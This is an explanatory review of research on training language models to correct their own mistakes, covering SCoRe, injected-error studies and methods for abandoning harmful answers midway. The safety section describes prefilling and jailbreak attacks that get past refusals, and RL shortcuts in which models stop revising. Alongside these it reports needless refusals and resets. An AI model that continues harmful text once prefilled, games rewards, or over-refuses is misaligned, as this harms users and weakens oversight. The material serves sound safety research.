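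Raising the temperature, so that the model picks less likely tokens more often, breaks most loops but does not correct the probabilities that produce them. In a version of the maze whose training walks also explored wrong exits, the model at temperature 1 took 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner. Reinforcement learning did not help much either in the one comparison available. Phi-4-reasoning and a version given a light round of additional RL looped about equally often. A longer or differently designed round might do more.

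A second kind of loop was much easier to fix. On one AIME problem, the small OpenThinker3 repeatedly reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Pipis and colleagues imitated this with a maze in which every exit is equally likely in the training data and a walker who reaches a dead end starts over. The model learned probabilities close to the correct 0.2, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. The most probable exit was the same on 80 per cent of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding kept leading to the same dead ends and solved only 44 per cent of the mazes. They then changed the training walks by lowering the probability of each exit already tried by 0.1 and giving the difference to the untried ones. The data were still fixed in advance and the loss was still ordinary next-token prediction, but greedy accuracy rose to 100 per cent and the model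 never tried an exit twice.

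## Teaching a model to correct its own mistakes

The maze walks were easy to improve because the right response to a dead end was obviously to try another exit. In a mathematical solution, a model has to identify a wrong step and then find a better one, and the people writing the training data can't know in advance which steps that model will get wrong. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind described an early and unusually thorough attempt to train this ability in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They compared two forms of SFT with their own reinforcement learning method, SCoRe, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Google has long since replaced.

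### Two attempts at the same problem

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solves a problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems with checkable answers. The model then receives a warning that its solution might contain an error, with an instruction to correct any error and rewrite the solution. The wording is always the same, whether the first answer was right or wrong, and the model gets no other feedback. An answer checker provides rewards during training but does not help the model during the test, which uses 500 problems kept out of training.

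Kumar and colleagues report five numbers: accuracy on the first attempt, accuracy on the second, the change between them, the share of all problems that go from wrong to right, and the share that go from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the difference between the last two shares, so a model can avoid a drop in accuracy by never revising its first answer.

Both SFT datasets came from Gemini 1.5 Flash's own outputs. For the first, which follows an earlier method called STaR, Kumar and colleagues had the model make two attempts at many problems and kept only the cases where a wrong first answer became right. They fine-tuned the model on these cases and ran this process three times. For the second, Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong answer from the model with a right answer it had given to the same problem, as if the right answer were a revision. This yields many more examples, since the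 model doesn't have to correct itself. Each dataset also had an extended version that added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer unchanged.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
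| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Asking the untrained model to check its work repaired 23 of the 500 answers and spoiled 79. STaR made this worse, probably because every example in its dataset ends with a changed answer, so a model that always changes its answer fits the data well. Pair-SFT mostly taught the model to spoil fewer answers. It repaired 27 and spoiled 18, a net gain of nine that could easily be luck. When Kumar and colleagues added the correct pairs, Pair-SFT no longer turned any wrong answers into right ones or right answers into wrong ones.

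### Two ways to fail

The first explanation is distribution shift, a form of exposure bias. During Pair-SFT training, Kumar and colleagues measured how often the model corrected wrong first attempts, using both a fixed set written by the initial model and new attempts by the model in its current state. Correction of the fixed set improved steadily on training problems and slightly on new ones, but correction of the model's current attempts got substantially worse. The dataset was on-policy when they collected it, but a modest amount of fine-tuning made it out of date.

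First-attempt accuracy was almost the same after Pair-SFT as before (52.4 against 52.6 per cent). Another possible cause of worse correction, that a model that improves has only its hardest mistakes left, therefore explains little here.

The programming experiments, which used Gemini 1.0 Pro, show the shift even more clearly, because Pair-SFT improved the model's repairs to another model's programs but not to its own. In one test, the model repaired faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. Pair-SFT raised its success rate from 47.3 to 59.8 per cent, nearly as high as SCoRe's 60.6. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points between attempts. Before Pair-SFT, accuracy had risen by 3.0 points between attempts.

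The other failure is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model meets the training objective by a shortcut without learning the intended behaviour. Kumar and colleagues measured the edit distance between each model's two attempts, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, and divided it by their combined length. The untrained model sometimes rewrote its solution heavily, but models trained with STaR or Pair-SFT often submitted the same solution twice.

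The SFT loss may encourage a model to copy the original solution. A revised solution tends to repeat much of the original, so a model that copies will predict most of the revision's tokens well, and the few tokens that differ carry no extra weight in the loss. Examples in which both solutions are right encourage copying further.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed too

RL on the model's own rollouts removes the distribution shift, because the model always trains on mistakes it currently makes. Kumar and colleagues first tried the simplest version, which rewards the second attempt for being right and does not train the first. Both attempts became more accurate, since they share the same weights, but the accuracy gap between them stayed the same instead of widening as the researchers had expected, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

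A model can earn the same reward with or without learning to revise. Suppose one model gets 50 per cent of the training problems right at first and 65 per cent after revision, while another gets 65 per cent right on its first attempt and then repeats its answers. Both earn the same reward, but only the first has learned to revise, which could help it on new problems that it initially gets wrong. However, a large network can easily learn to answer the training problems directly.

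SCoRe makes this shortcut less attractive in two stages. The first rewards the second attempt while penalising any change in the first:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(y_2) - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two attempts, and $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the distribution of first attempts has moved from the original model's, and $\beta_2$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. When the penalty keeps this distribution fixed, the model can increase its reward only by improving its revisions.

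The second stage trains both attempts and adds a progress bonus to the reward for the second, which becomes

$$r(y_2) + \alpha\,\bigl(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\bigr)$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the value used in the experiments, the reward is 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for an answer that stays wrong, and $-10$ for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Without the bonus, correcting a wrong answer and keeping a right one would each earn 1. The first attempt gets credit only for its own correctness, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose and then correcting itself.

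On MATH, the trained model's accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points between its first and second attempts, as it corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right ones to wrong. The paper's headline figure is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction over the base model. Of those points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. A model that always repeated its first answer would have improved on the base model by 11.2 points. Among problems the model initially got wrong, the share it corrected rose with training from just under 10 per cent to 14.5 per cent, even though the remaining mistakes were probably harder to correct.

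The coding result is better evidence that the model learned to repair its mistakes. On HumanEval, SCoRe's first attempts were slightly worse than the base model's (52.4 against 53.7 per cent), but its second attempts reached 64.6 per cent. The share of programs that went from wrong to right nearly doubled, from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent.

Revision also made better use of computation on MATH. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of those solutions for revisions raised it by 10.5.

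Removing parts of SCoRe reduced the gain between attempts, to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the progress bonus. These reductions each amount to about ten problems, so the exact contribution of each part is uncertain. Training on single attempts alone gave the highest first-attempt accuracy, 61.8 per cent, but the second attempt then lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

In these experiments, on-policy data were necessary for clearly positive self-correction but not sufficient, because ordinary RL used them and still collapsed. The evidence that they were necessary is less complete, since SCoRe differs from the SFT baselines in its loss and its use of failed attempts as well as in its data. In the closest comparison, which replaced RL with STaR in SCoRe's second stage, accuracy rose by 2.2 points between attempts, half of SCoRe's gain, and was lower than SCoRe's on both attempts.

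A more recent result also favours training that involves the model's own exploration. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) has a model work on a problem over several steps, with restarts, then trains it on the successful traces. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions, the rate at which wrong answers became right rose from about 29 to 51 per cent, while an SFT baseline stayed at the untrained model's level. These were training problems, though, so the gain may be partly due to the model remembering answers. On coding problems with Qwen3-8B, the method lowered the rate.

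### Correction inside a single answer

In Kumar's set-up, the model receives an instruction when it should look for a mistake. A model writing a single answer gets no such cue, so it must interrupt itself just after writing a confident but wrong step.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked whether a model has to learn to correct its mistakes during pretraining or can learn this later. They trained models from scratch on artificial word problems, such as working out how many backpacks a school has from a chain of relations. Each step of a solution names a quantity and calculates it. The typical mistake is to name a quantity before the solution has established the values it depends on. Ye and colleagues inserted such mistakes into the training solutions at a chosen rate, and followed each one with a special token that retracts it and then a correct continuation.

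Models trained on these solutions did much better than models trained on the same number of tokens without errors. On problems with 23 operations, when training had covered at most 15, an error rate of 0.5 in the training data raised accuracy from 78 to 94 per cent. The models did not learn to make frequent mistakes, and those trained with an error rate of 0.2 retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. Leaving the inserted errors out of the loss made little difference.

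Detecting mistakes was much easier than correcting them. Ye and colleagues took a model that had seen only correct solutions and trained a small add-on to read its internal state. The add-on detected with 99 per cent accuracy whether the model was ready to calculate a given quantity, and it flagged about 60 per cent of the model's first mistakes. But when they used such a detector to make the model regenerate bad sentences, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78 to about 80 per cent. The model's internal state often indicated that a step was wrong even when the model could not produce a better one.

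They then tried to teach a model to correct its mistakes after it had already been trained on error-free solutions. One method was LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives average accuracy over all the tests, with an error rate of 0.2 where errors were included.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8% |
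| Error-free pretraining, then LoRA on errors and corrections | 85.2–92.9% |
| Error-free pretraining, then full fine-tuning on errors and corrections | 96.9% |
| Errors and corrections throughout pretraining | 96.2–96.3% |

LoRA barely helped at best, and its smallest configurations did harm. Full fine-tuning worked, but it needed as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that examples of correction should be included in pretraining.

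Their results also undercut any general claim that finished texts cannot teach correction. The successful models trained on a fixed dataset with ordinary next-token prediction, and a program had chosen the errors at random. Even fake errors worked, made by inserting a later step too early and retracting it, without checking whether it was a mistake. This simpler method gave an average of 95.5 per cent at a rate of 0.1, but it backfired at 0.5, where the average fell to 74.6 per cent.

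### Injected errors and natural ones

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on models that had already had ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. One in five training solutions contained one to four injected errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They excluded the errors themselves from the loss.

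The benefits were small. Accuracy in multiplication was less than 5 points higher than with training on clean solutions. On Sudoku it was roughly 10 points higher for two of the models and no higher for the third.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error. The injection program had inserted some of these errors, and models fine-tuned on clean solutions had made the others naturally. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94 per cent of the injected errors but only 8 per cent of the natural ones. For Gemma on multiplication, the figures were 83 and 20 per cent. On multiplication, Qwen recognised 78 per cent of the natural errors but corrected only 40 per cent of them, compared with 99 per cent of the injected ones. Often a model flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

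The injected errors were not obviously unrealistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues collected 100 natural errors from each model and sampled 10,000 candidate errors from their program at the same places. At least 95 of each model's 100 errors appeared word for word among the candidates.

However, matching the wording may not be enough. A program can insert an error at a step the model would have got right, so that the written number conflicts with the model's prediction. A natural error is a step to which a very similar model gave the highest probability, so there may be no such conflict to detect. This would also explain why the models repeated their mistakes. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that training has to match the errors a model makes in the context where they occur.

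It is harder to explain why random errors were good enough for Ye's models. Length of training is a more promising explanation than ease of checking. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps with four examples in each, whereas Ye's models saw errors and corrections throughout pretraining or for an equally long period afterwards. Ye's word problems are easy to check, because the earlier steps show whether a quantity is ready, but Sudoku moves are also easy to check, and recognition of natural errors nearly disappeared in Sudoku.

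### Training on the model's own errors

The obvious remedy is to let the model make the mistakes and have something else supply the corrections, as DAgger does. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each of the model's wrong solutions and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the model that could also see a worked solution then continued from the error, and Qiu and Agarwal kept the continuations that were self-contained and reached the right answer. They replaced 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the updates in a baseline training method with SFT on these corrections.

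The models learned to predict corrections. On questions held out from training, the loss on the correction text fell further as the share of corrections increased. But when the models had to continue from an error on their own, they scored below the baseline with all three mixtures. Training on corrections alone also lowered accuracy on five competition benchmarks, by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger.

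Loss can fall without recovery improving because, under teacher forcing, the model can become good at continuing a repair while remaining unlikely to begin one. The experiment cannot settle the matter, since it had only 25 and 20 held-out questions and the untrained models already answered 86 to 92 per cent of them correctly.

Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train a Leader*, also gained little from SFT on such data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to combine answers from a team of other models. Before RL, they prompted it to combine one of its wrong answers and one of its right answers into a solution that starts badly and then corrects itself, and fine-tuned it on these solutions. This typically added 1 to 2 per cent to the accuracy that RL reached without it. They did not isolate how much correction the SFT stage taught, and RL may have taught much of it.

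Other researchers still train on the model's own errors but change the loss. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses preference pairs in which both continuations follow the same wrong step and only the preferred one corrects it. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) also starts from the model's own wrong prefixes, but adds a written analysis of the error and trains with policy gradients, the type of update used in RL.

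A more successful use of SFT teaches the model to avoid mistakes instead of correcting them. In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds its first error and writes a single step to replace it. SFT then trains the model on the steps before the error, followed by the new step. Because the wrong step is left out, the model learns to avoid the error. In the earlier formula, this lowers the chance of a slip and leaves the chance of repair unchanged. After SFT and a round of RL, accuracy on a set of olympiad-level problems was almost 14 points above the original model's.

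Yang and colleagues also measured how much a wrong step matters on problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model reached a right answer 0.0713 per cent of the time when it continued after the wrong step, 0.0726 per cent when it restarted just before that step, and 1.56 per cent when it started from the replacement step. On problems this hard, a model that recognised its error and went back would gain almost nothing, because it wouldn't know what to do instead.

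### Correction learned from demonstrations

On easier errors, the ability to correct is often already there. Tsui extended the 1 + 1 comparison to harder problems and measured the gap. The *blind spot* is the proportion by which accuracy drops when the error is in the model's reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

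Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent without any training, so much of the problem was that the models did not start checking. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on these tests rose from 57 to 90 per cent, almost matching that of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it.

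*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) supports this view. All the models tested, including those not advertised as self-correcting, sometimes recovered from errors inserted into their reasoning. With R1 excluded, success rates still fell by an average of 78.1 per cent in models below 30 billion parameters and 41.7 per cent in larger ones.

A missing trigger should be easier to teach than a missing skill, and SFT did teach it. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0 per cent. The tests were about mathematics but more than 98 per cent of the traces were not, so the model had not simply learned the relevant mathematics.

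The models' different starting points may explain why this result seems to conflict with Ye's finding that LoRA cannot add correction. Ye's models had never been trained on corrections of any kind. Llama had been trained on a large part of the internet, including examples of people changing their minds, and could already fix many of the same errors when they came from a user. A small update may be able to bring out this kind of ability but not create it.

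The most direct counter-evidence comes from two Llama models that DeepSeek trained to reason through SFT on 600,000 finished reasoning traces from another model. Tsui found that their blind spots were on average 84.1 per cent smaller than those of the models he compared them with. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the blind spot disappeared on both sets of multi-step mathematics problems. Long chain-of-thought demonstrations can therefore teach a model to backtrack, even though the mistakes in them are another model's.

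These results depend on injected errors, which Wu and colleagues found much easier to recognise than natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. For the rest, the models may have lacked the knowledge as well as the trigger.

Even so, current reasoning models recover from many natural errors. Qiu and Agarwal cut off solutions by Qwen3 models just after an error and had the same models continue with thinking enabled. Without any hint, the models repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution in 48.5 per cent of attempts at 1.7 billion parameters, 66.0 per cent at 4 billion and 63.0 per cent at 8 billion. They were much worse at identifying errors on request, flagging only 13.0 to 25.5 per cent of the incorrect partial solutions in a separate set, even with a worked solution to compare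 against.

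## Teaching a model to abandon a harmful response partway through

A model that notices its error on the hardest mathematics problems may have nothing better to write, but a model that has begun a harmful answer can always refuse. It only has to learn to start refusing partway through a response that has so far complied. Ordinary safety data rarely include examples of this, since nearly all the refusals in them begin at the first word.

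### Why refusals sit in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into a response the effect of safety training reaches. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then fed each answer to two versions of the same model, one with safety training and one with only pretraining, and compared the next-token distributions at every position $k$:

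$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\bigr)$$

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the safety-trained model's next-token predictions diverged from the base model's much more at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts the next token much as the base model would. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when it wrote its own opening, but produced harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

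Such a shallow change is enough to pass ordinary safety tests. The base version of Llama-2-7B answered 68.6 per cent of the requests harmfully, but only 16.4 per cent when its reply started with "I cannot" and 2.1 per cent when it started with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining has already taught the model how refusals continue, so safety training mainly has to teach the opening words, and SFT changes little after "I cannot".

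Reinforcement learning does not automatically teach a model to abandon a harmful response partway through. Qi and colleagues point out that once a model reliably opens with a refusal, its own rollouts almost never contain a harmful beginning, so there is nothing for the reward to penalise. The model's inability to recover appears only when an unlucky sample or a manipulated prompt gets it past its usual opening.

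*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, that the token-by-token loss gives weaker training signals at later positions. If that were the main obstacle, training on refusals at later positions should not help much.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues tried exactly this. Each of their recovery examples consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

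$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\bigr]$$

The first term trains the model on the refusal but not on the harmful opening. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on harmless requests $x'$ paired with its own earlier answers $y'$, to preserve its helpfulness. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2, and 256 harmful requests were enough.

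The researchers also varied the maximum length of the harmful openings used in training. The table gives the percentage of continuations that were harmful after supplied openings of different lengths. The last column is the model's win rate against an older model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

| Longest opening in training | After 5 tokens | After 20 | After 40 | After 160 | AlpacaEval |
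|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery examples | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 | 51.8 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 | 50.9 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 | 50.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 50.1 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 49.5 |

This is unusually clean evidence that the coverage of prefixes matters, because the last four rows share the same loss, requests and refusals and differ only in the length of the harmful openings. It is also evidence that SFT can supply much of that coverage, since the dataset was fixed and the model wrote none of the harmful openings during training. Protection extends beyond the trained length but weakens as the openings get longer. Helpfulness fell by about two points on AlpacaEval, with little change on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Recovery training helped less against some manipulated prompts, one type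 of which still succeeded in 53.5 per cent of cases, down from 82.5 per cent.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer openings. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused in 47 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused in at most 1.3 per cent. Recovery training did not make the model more cautious in general. It refused 12.8 per cent of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, compared with 14.0 per cent for the original.

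The same researchers found that models often detect the harm in a response without acting on it. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful response restored refusals without any training. Without the marker, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, refused in fewer than 25 per cent of cases after 100 harmful tokens. With it, the model refused in over 95 per cent of cases even after 500. In several open models, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the marker distinguished harmful from harmless text with more than 99.5 per cent accuracy. As with the word "Wait" in Tsui's experiments, the marker's effect suggests that the models lack a trigger for refusing more than the ability to refuse, which may be why 256 requests had such a large effect.

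Developers have since adopted the idea. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT on conversations whose earlier turns contain violations, so that the model learns to recover and refuse further harmful requests. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes choosing the bad openings more deliberately. For each refusal, the method searches a set of corrupted openings for the one that most favours a harmful continuation, then trains the model to give the refusal after that opening.

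Constructed openings still differ from what a model would write itself. Qi and colleagues generated harmful text with a copy of the model that had lost its safeguards, cut it off at a random token, often mid-sentence, and followed it with a refusal. They acknowledge that neither people nor models would naturally produce such text. A safety-trained model may slip into harmful content more gradually, for example by beginning with a disclaimer or a fictional frame, and learning to recover from a blatant opening may not teach it to recover in these cases.

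### A token that discards the answer

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, tested recovery on text that the models wrote themselves. They added a reset token to the vocabulary. When the model produces it, the software hides everything before it from the user, and the model writes a new answer with that text still in its context.

The training data came from an existing human preference dataset, in which each prompt has a safe and an unsafe answer. The researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier judged the remaining opening unsafe. They then used SFT to train the model to continue from that opening with the reset token and the safe answer. As in Qi's method, they masked the unsafe opening, so its tokens did not count towards the loss.

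The second stage was DPO on two kinds of pairs. In the first, both answers share an unsafe opening, and the preferred one resets while the rejected one continues. The second kind is meant to discourage needless resets. The preferred answer is complete and safe, while the rejected one begins safely, resets and then turns unsafe.

The researchers trained the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and tested them on 1,033 harmful prompts. They trained the control models on the same data without resets. The last column gives the reset rate when they supplied the opening of a compliant response.

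| Model and training | Unsafe answers, control | Unsafe answers, reset model | Resets in the model's own text | Resets after a supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemma, SFT and DPO | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% | 92.7% |
| Llama, SFT | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% | 98.9% |

After SFT alone, both models reset more than half the time when someone else had written the opening, but hardly ever in their own text. Part of this difference is harmless, because most of their own answers were safe. But Gemma still gave unsafe answers 9.0 per cent of the time and reset only 2.4 per cent, so it reset after at most about a fifth of its unsafe beginnings. Llama did so after at most 1 in 25. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sudoku, where models recognised injected errors but missed their own.

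DPO largely removed this problem, even though its pairs were also fixed in advance and their text did not come from the models being trained. The resets therefore did not depend on on-policy training. Results from random sampling also support this. Sampling at temperature 1 raised the share of unsafe answers from 10.8 to 25.2 per cent for the Gemma control model, but only from 6.1 to 7.6 per cent for the reset model. However, DPO does not always add so much. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), recovery-style data helped DPO less than it helped an SFT-based method.

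The training also caused many needless resets. On these prompts, the control models gave unsafe answers 5 to 11 per cent of the time, while the reset models started again in at least half of their answers. The design of the DPO pairs may be responsible. Every rejected answer with a reset ends in unsafe text, so the model can learn to avoid the unsafe ending without learning that resetting a safe answer is wasteful. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention pairs that would have taught the model not to reset safe answers, but did not try them.

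Making resets much less likely during generation doubled Llama's rate of unsafe answers to about 3 per cent, still below the control model's 5.2 per cent. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from better first attempts. On harmful prompts, resets delayed the visible answer by about a second and reduced throughput by 12 per cent. In evaluations unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness, fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma and rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama.

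### Training on the model's own violations

Discarding a whole answer makes sense when the request is dangerous, but not when the answer is pages of useful code with one offensive comment. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets the model go back to a chosen point and replace only the bad passage. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplified this method and added a reinforcement learning stage in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*.

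Each SFT example starts with a safe answer from the model being trained, with a violation inserted at a plausible place. The model learns to produce a token naming the type of violation, another giving the number of tokens to delete, and then the rest of the original answer. The quality of the model's answers hardly suffered, because the safe text was its own. A judge preferred the new model to the standard one in 49.4 per cent of comparisons, against 28.2 per cent for a model trained on data built by the earlier method.

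In the RL stage, the model writes complete answers and another language model, the critic, looks for violations. The rewards are as follows.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Backtracks from a violation and continues well | +1 |
| Backtracks from a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Backtracks from safe text | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |

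This penalises needless backtracking, which the reset token's DPO pairs did only weakly. Suppose that the text so far contains a violation with probability $p$ and that every correction succeeds. The expected reward is $1 - 2p$ for leaving the text alone and $1.5p - 0.5$ for backtracking, so backtracking has the higher reward only if $p$ is above about 0.43. Sel and colleagues give only indirect evidence on whether the model backtracks too often. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within half a point of the original models'.

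Five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters were trained. The table shows the range of harmful responses across these models, first to ordinary harmful requests and then in a test that inserts harmful material after a harmless beginning.

| Training | Harmful requests | Inserted violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| RL without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
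| SFT on backtracking | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| SFT and RL on backtracking | 1–2% | 3–7% |

RL added nothing measurable on inserted violations, which SFT had already covered with very similar examples. On ordinary harmful requests, where the violations are the model's own, RL removed most of the failures that remained after SFT. One of the trained models was shown to rely on backtracking, as its rate of harmful responses rose from 1 to 18 per cent when the researchers blocked the backtracking tokens. Training did not produce the behaviour collapse that Kumar and colleagues saw in mathematics, where the model improved its first attempt and stopped revising. One possible reason is that the RL loss included a small SFT term, which kept training the model on backtracking demonstrations.

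The gain over SFT is large, but its cause is less certain. The RL stage added the model's own violations, a critic's judgements and 550 hours of computation on top of the 250 that SFT used. A longer round of SFT on corrected versions of the model's own violations might have closed some of the gap.

Two related RL methods allow a more direct comparison of constructed and self-produced openings. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, which starts some rollouts from another model's unsafe reasoning and rewards a safe final answer. It also starts harmless requests from overcautious reasoning, so the model has to recover from needless refusals. Compared with plain RL, RECAP improved scores by an average of 12.3 per cent on openly harmful requests, 21.0 per cent on disguised ones and 7.8 per cent on a test of needless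 refusal. Openings from another model can therefore be useful in RL too.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own openings instead. A monitoring model finds where a rollout turns unsafe, and the training program saves the text up to that point and starts new rollouts from it. This avoids the difficulty Qi and colleagues identified, because the model keeps training on its failures even when they are rare. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark.

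| Model | Original | Plain RL | RECAP (another model's openings) | Self-ReSET (own openings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

The model's own openings worked better in all three cases, though by less than two points for the Llama model. Willingness to answer harmless questions on XSTest rose for the first two models and fell from 98.8 to 96.4 per cent for Qwen3. The openings differed in where they broke off as well as in who wrote them, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) suggests that authorship matters even without RL, since a small student model ended up safer when its teacher scored the student's own text than when the student imitated the teacher's.

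Models trained on their own failures were still vulnerable when their reasoning turned harmful gradually. On a test of such cases, the two DeepSeek models recovered 23.5 and 37 per cent of the time with Self-ReSET, compared with 2.0 and 10.5 per cent with RECAP.

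## Teaching a model to say when it does not know

Anyone who reads a harmful passage can write a suitable refusal, because the harm is visible in the text. But whether "I don't know" is the right reply to a question depends on what the particular model has learned, which the writer of a training example can't see. Exposure bias doesn't cause this problem, because the problem is present at the first token of the answer, before the model has read any of its own output.

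### Knowledge that the writer cannot see

Researchers usually say that a model knows an answer if it gives that answer at least some of the time when asked. An SFT example can state the correct answer or say "I don't know", and its effect depends on whether the model already knows the answer.

| | Example states the answer | Example says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Rewards saying what it knows | Rewards withholding what it knows |
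| Model does not know the answer | Rewards guessing | Rewards admitting ignorance |

The writer chooses the column without being able to see the row.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out this argument in a 2023 talk, *RL and Truthfulness*, which The Decoder summarised. His example was a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the title, *Solo*, was missing from the model's pretraining data, training it on the correct answer teaches it to make up answers. Schulman thought that SFT could teach a model how to express doubt, but that RL was needed to teach it when to express it.

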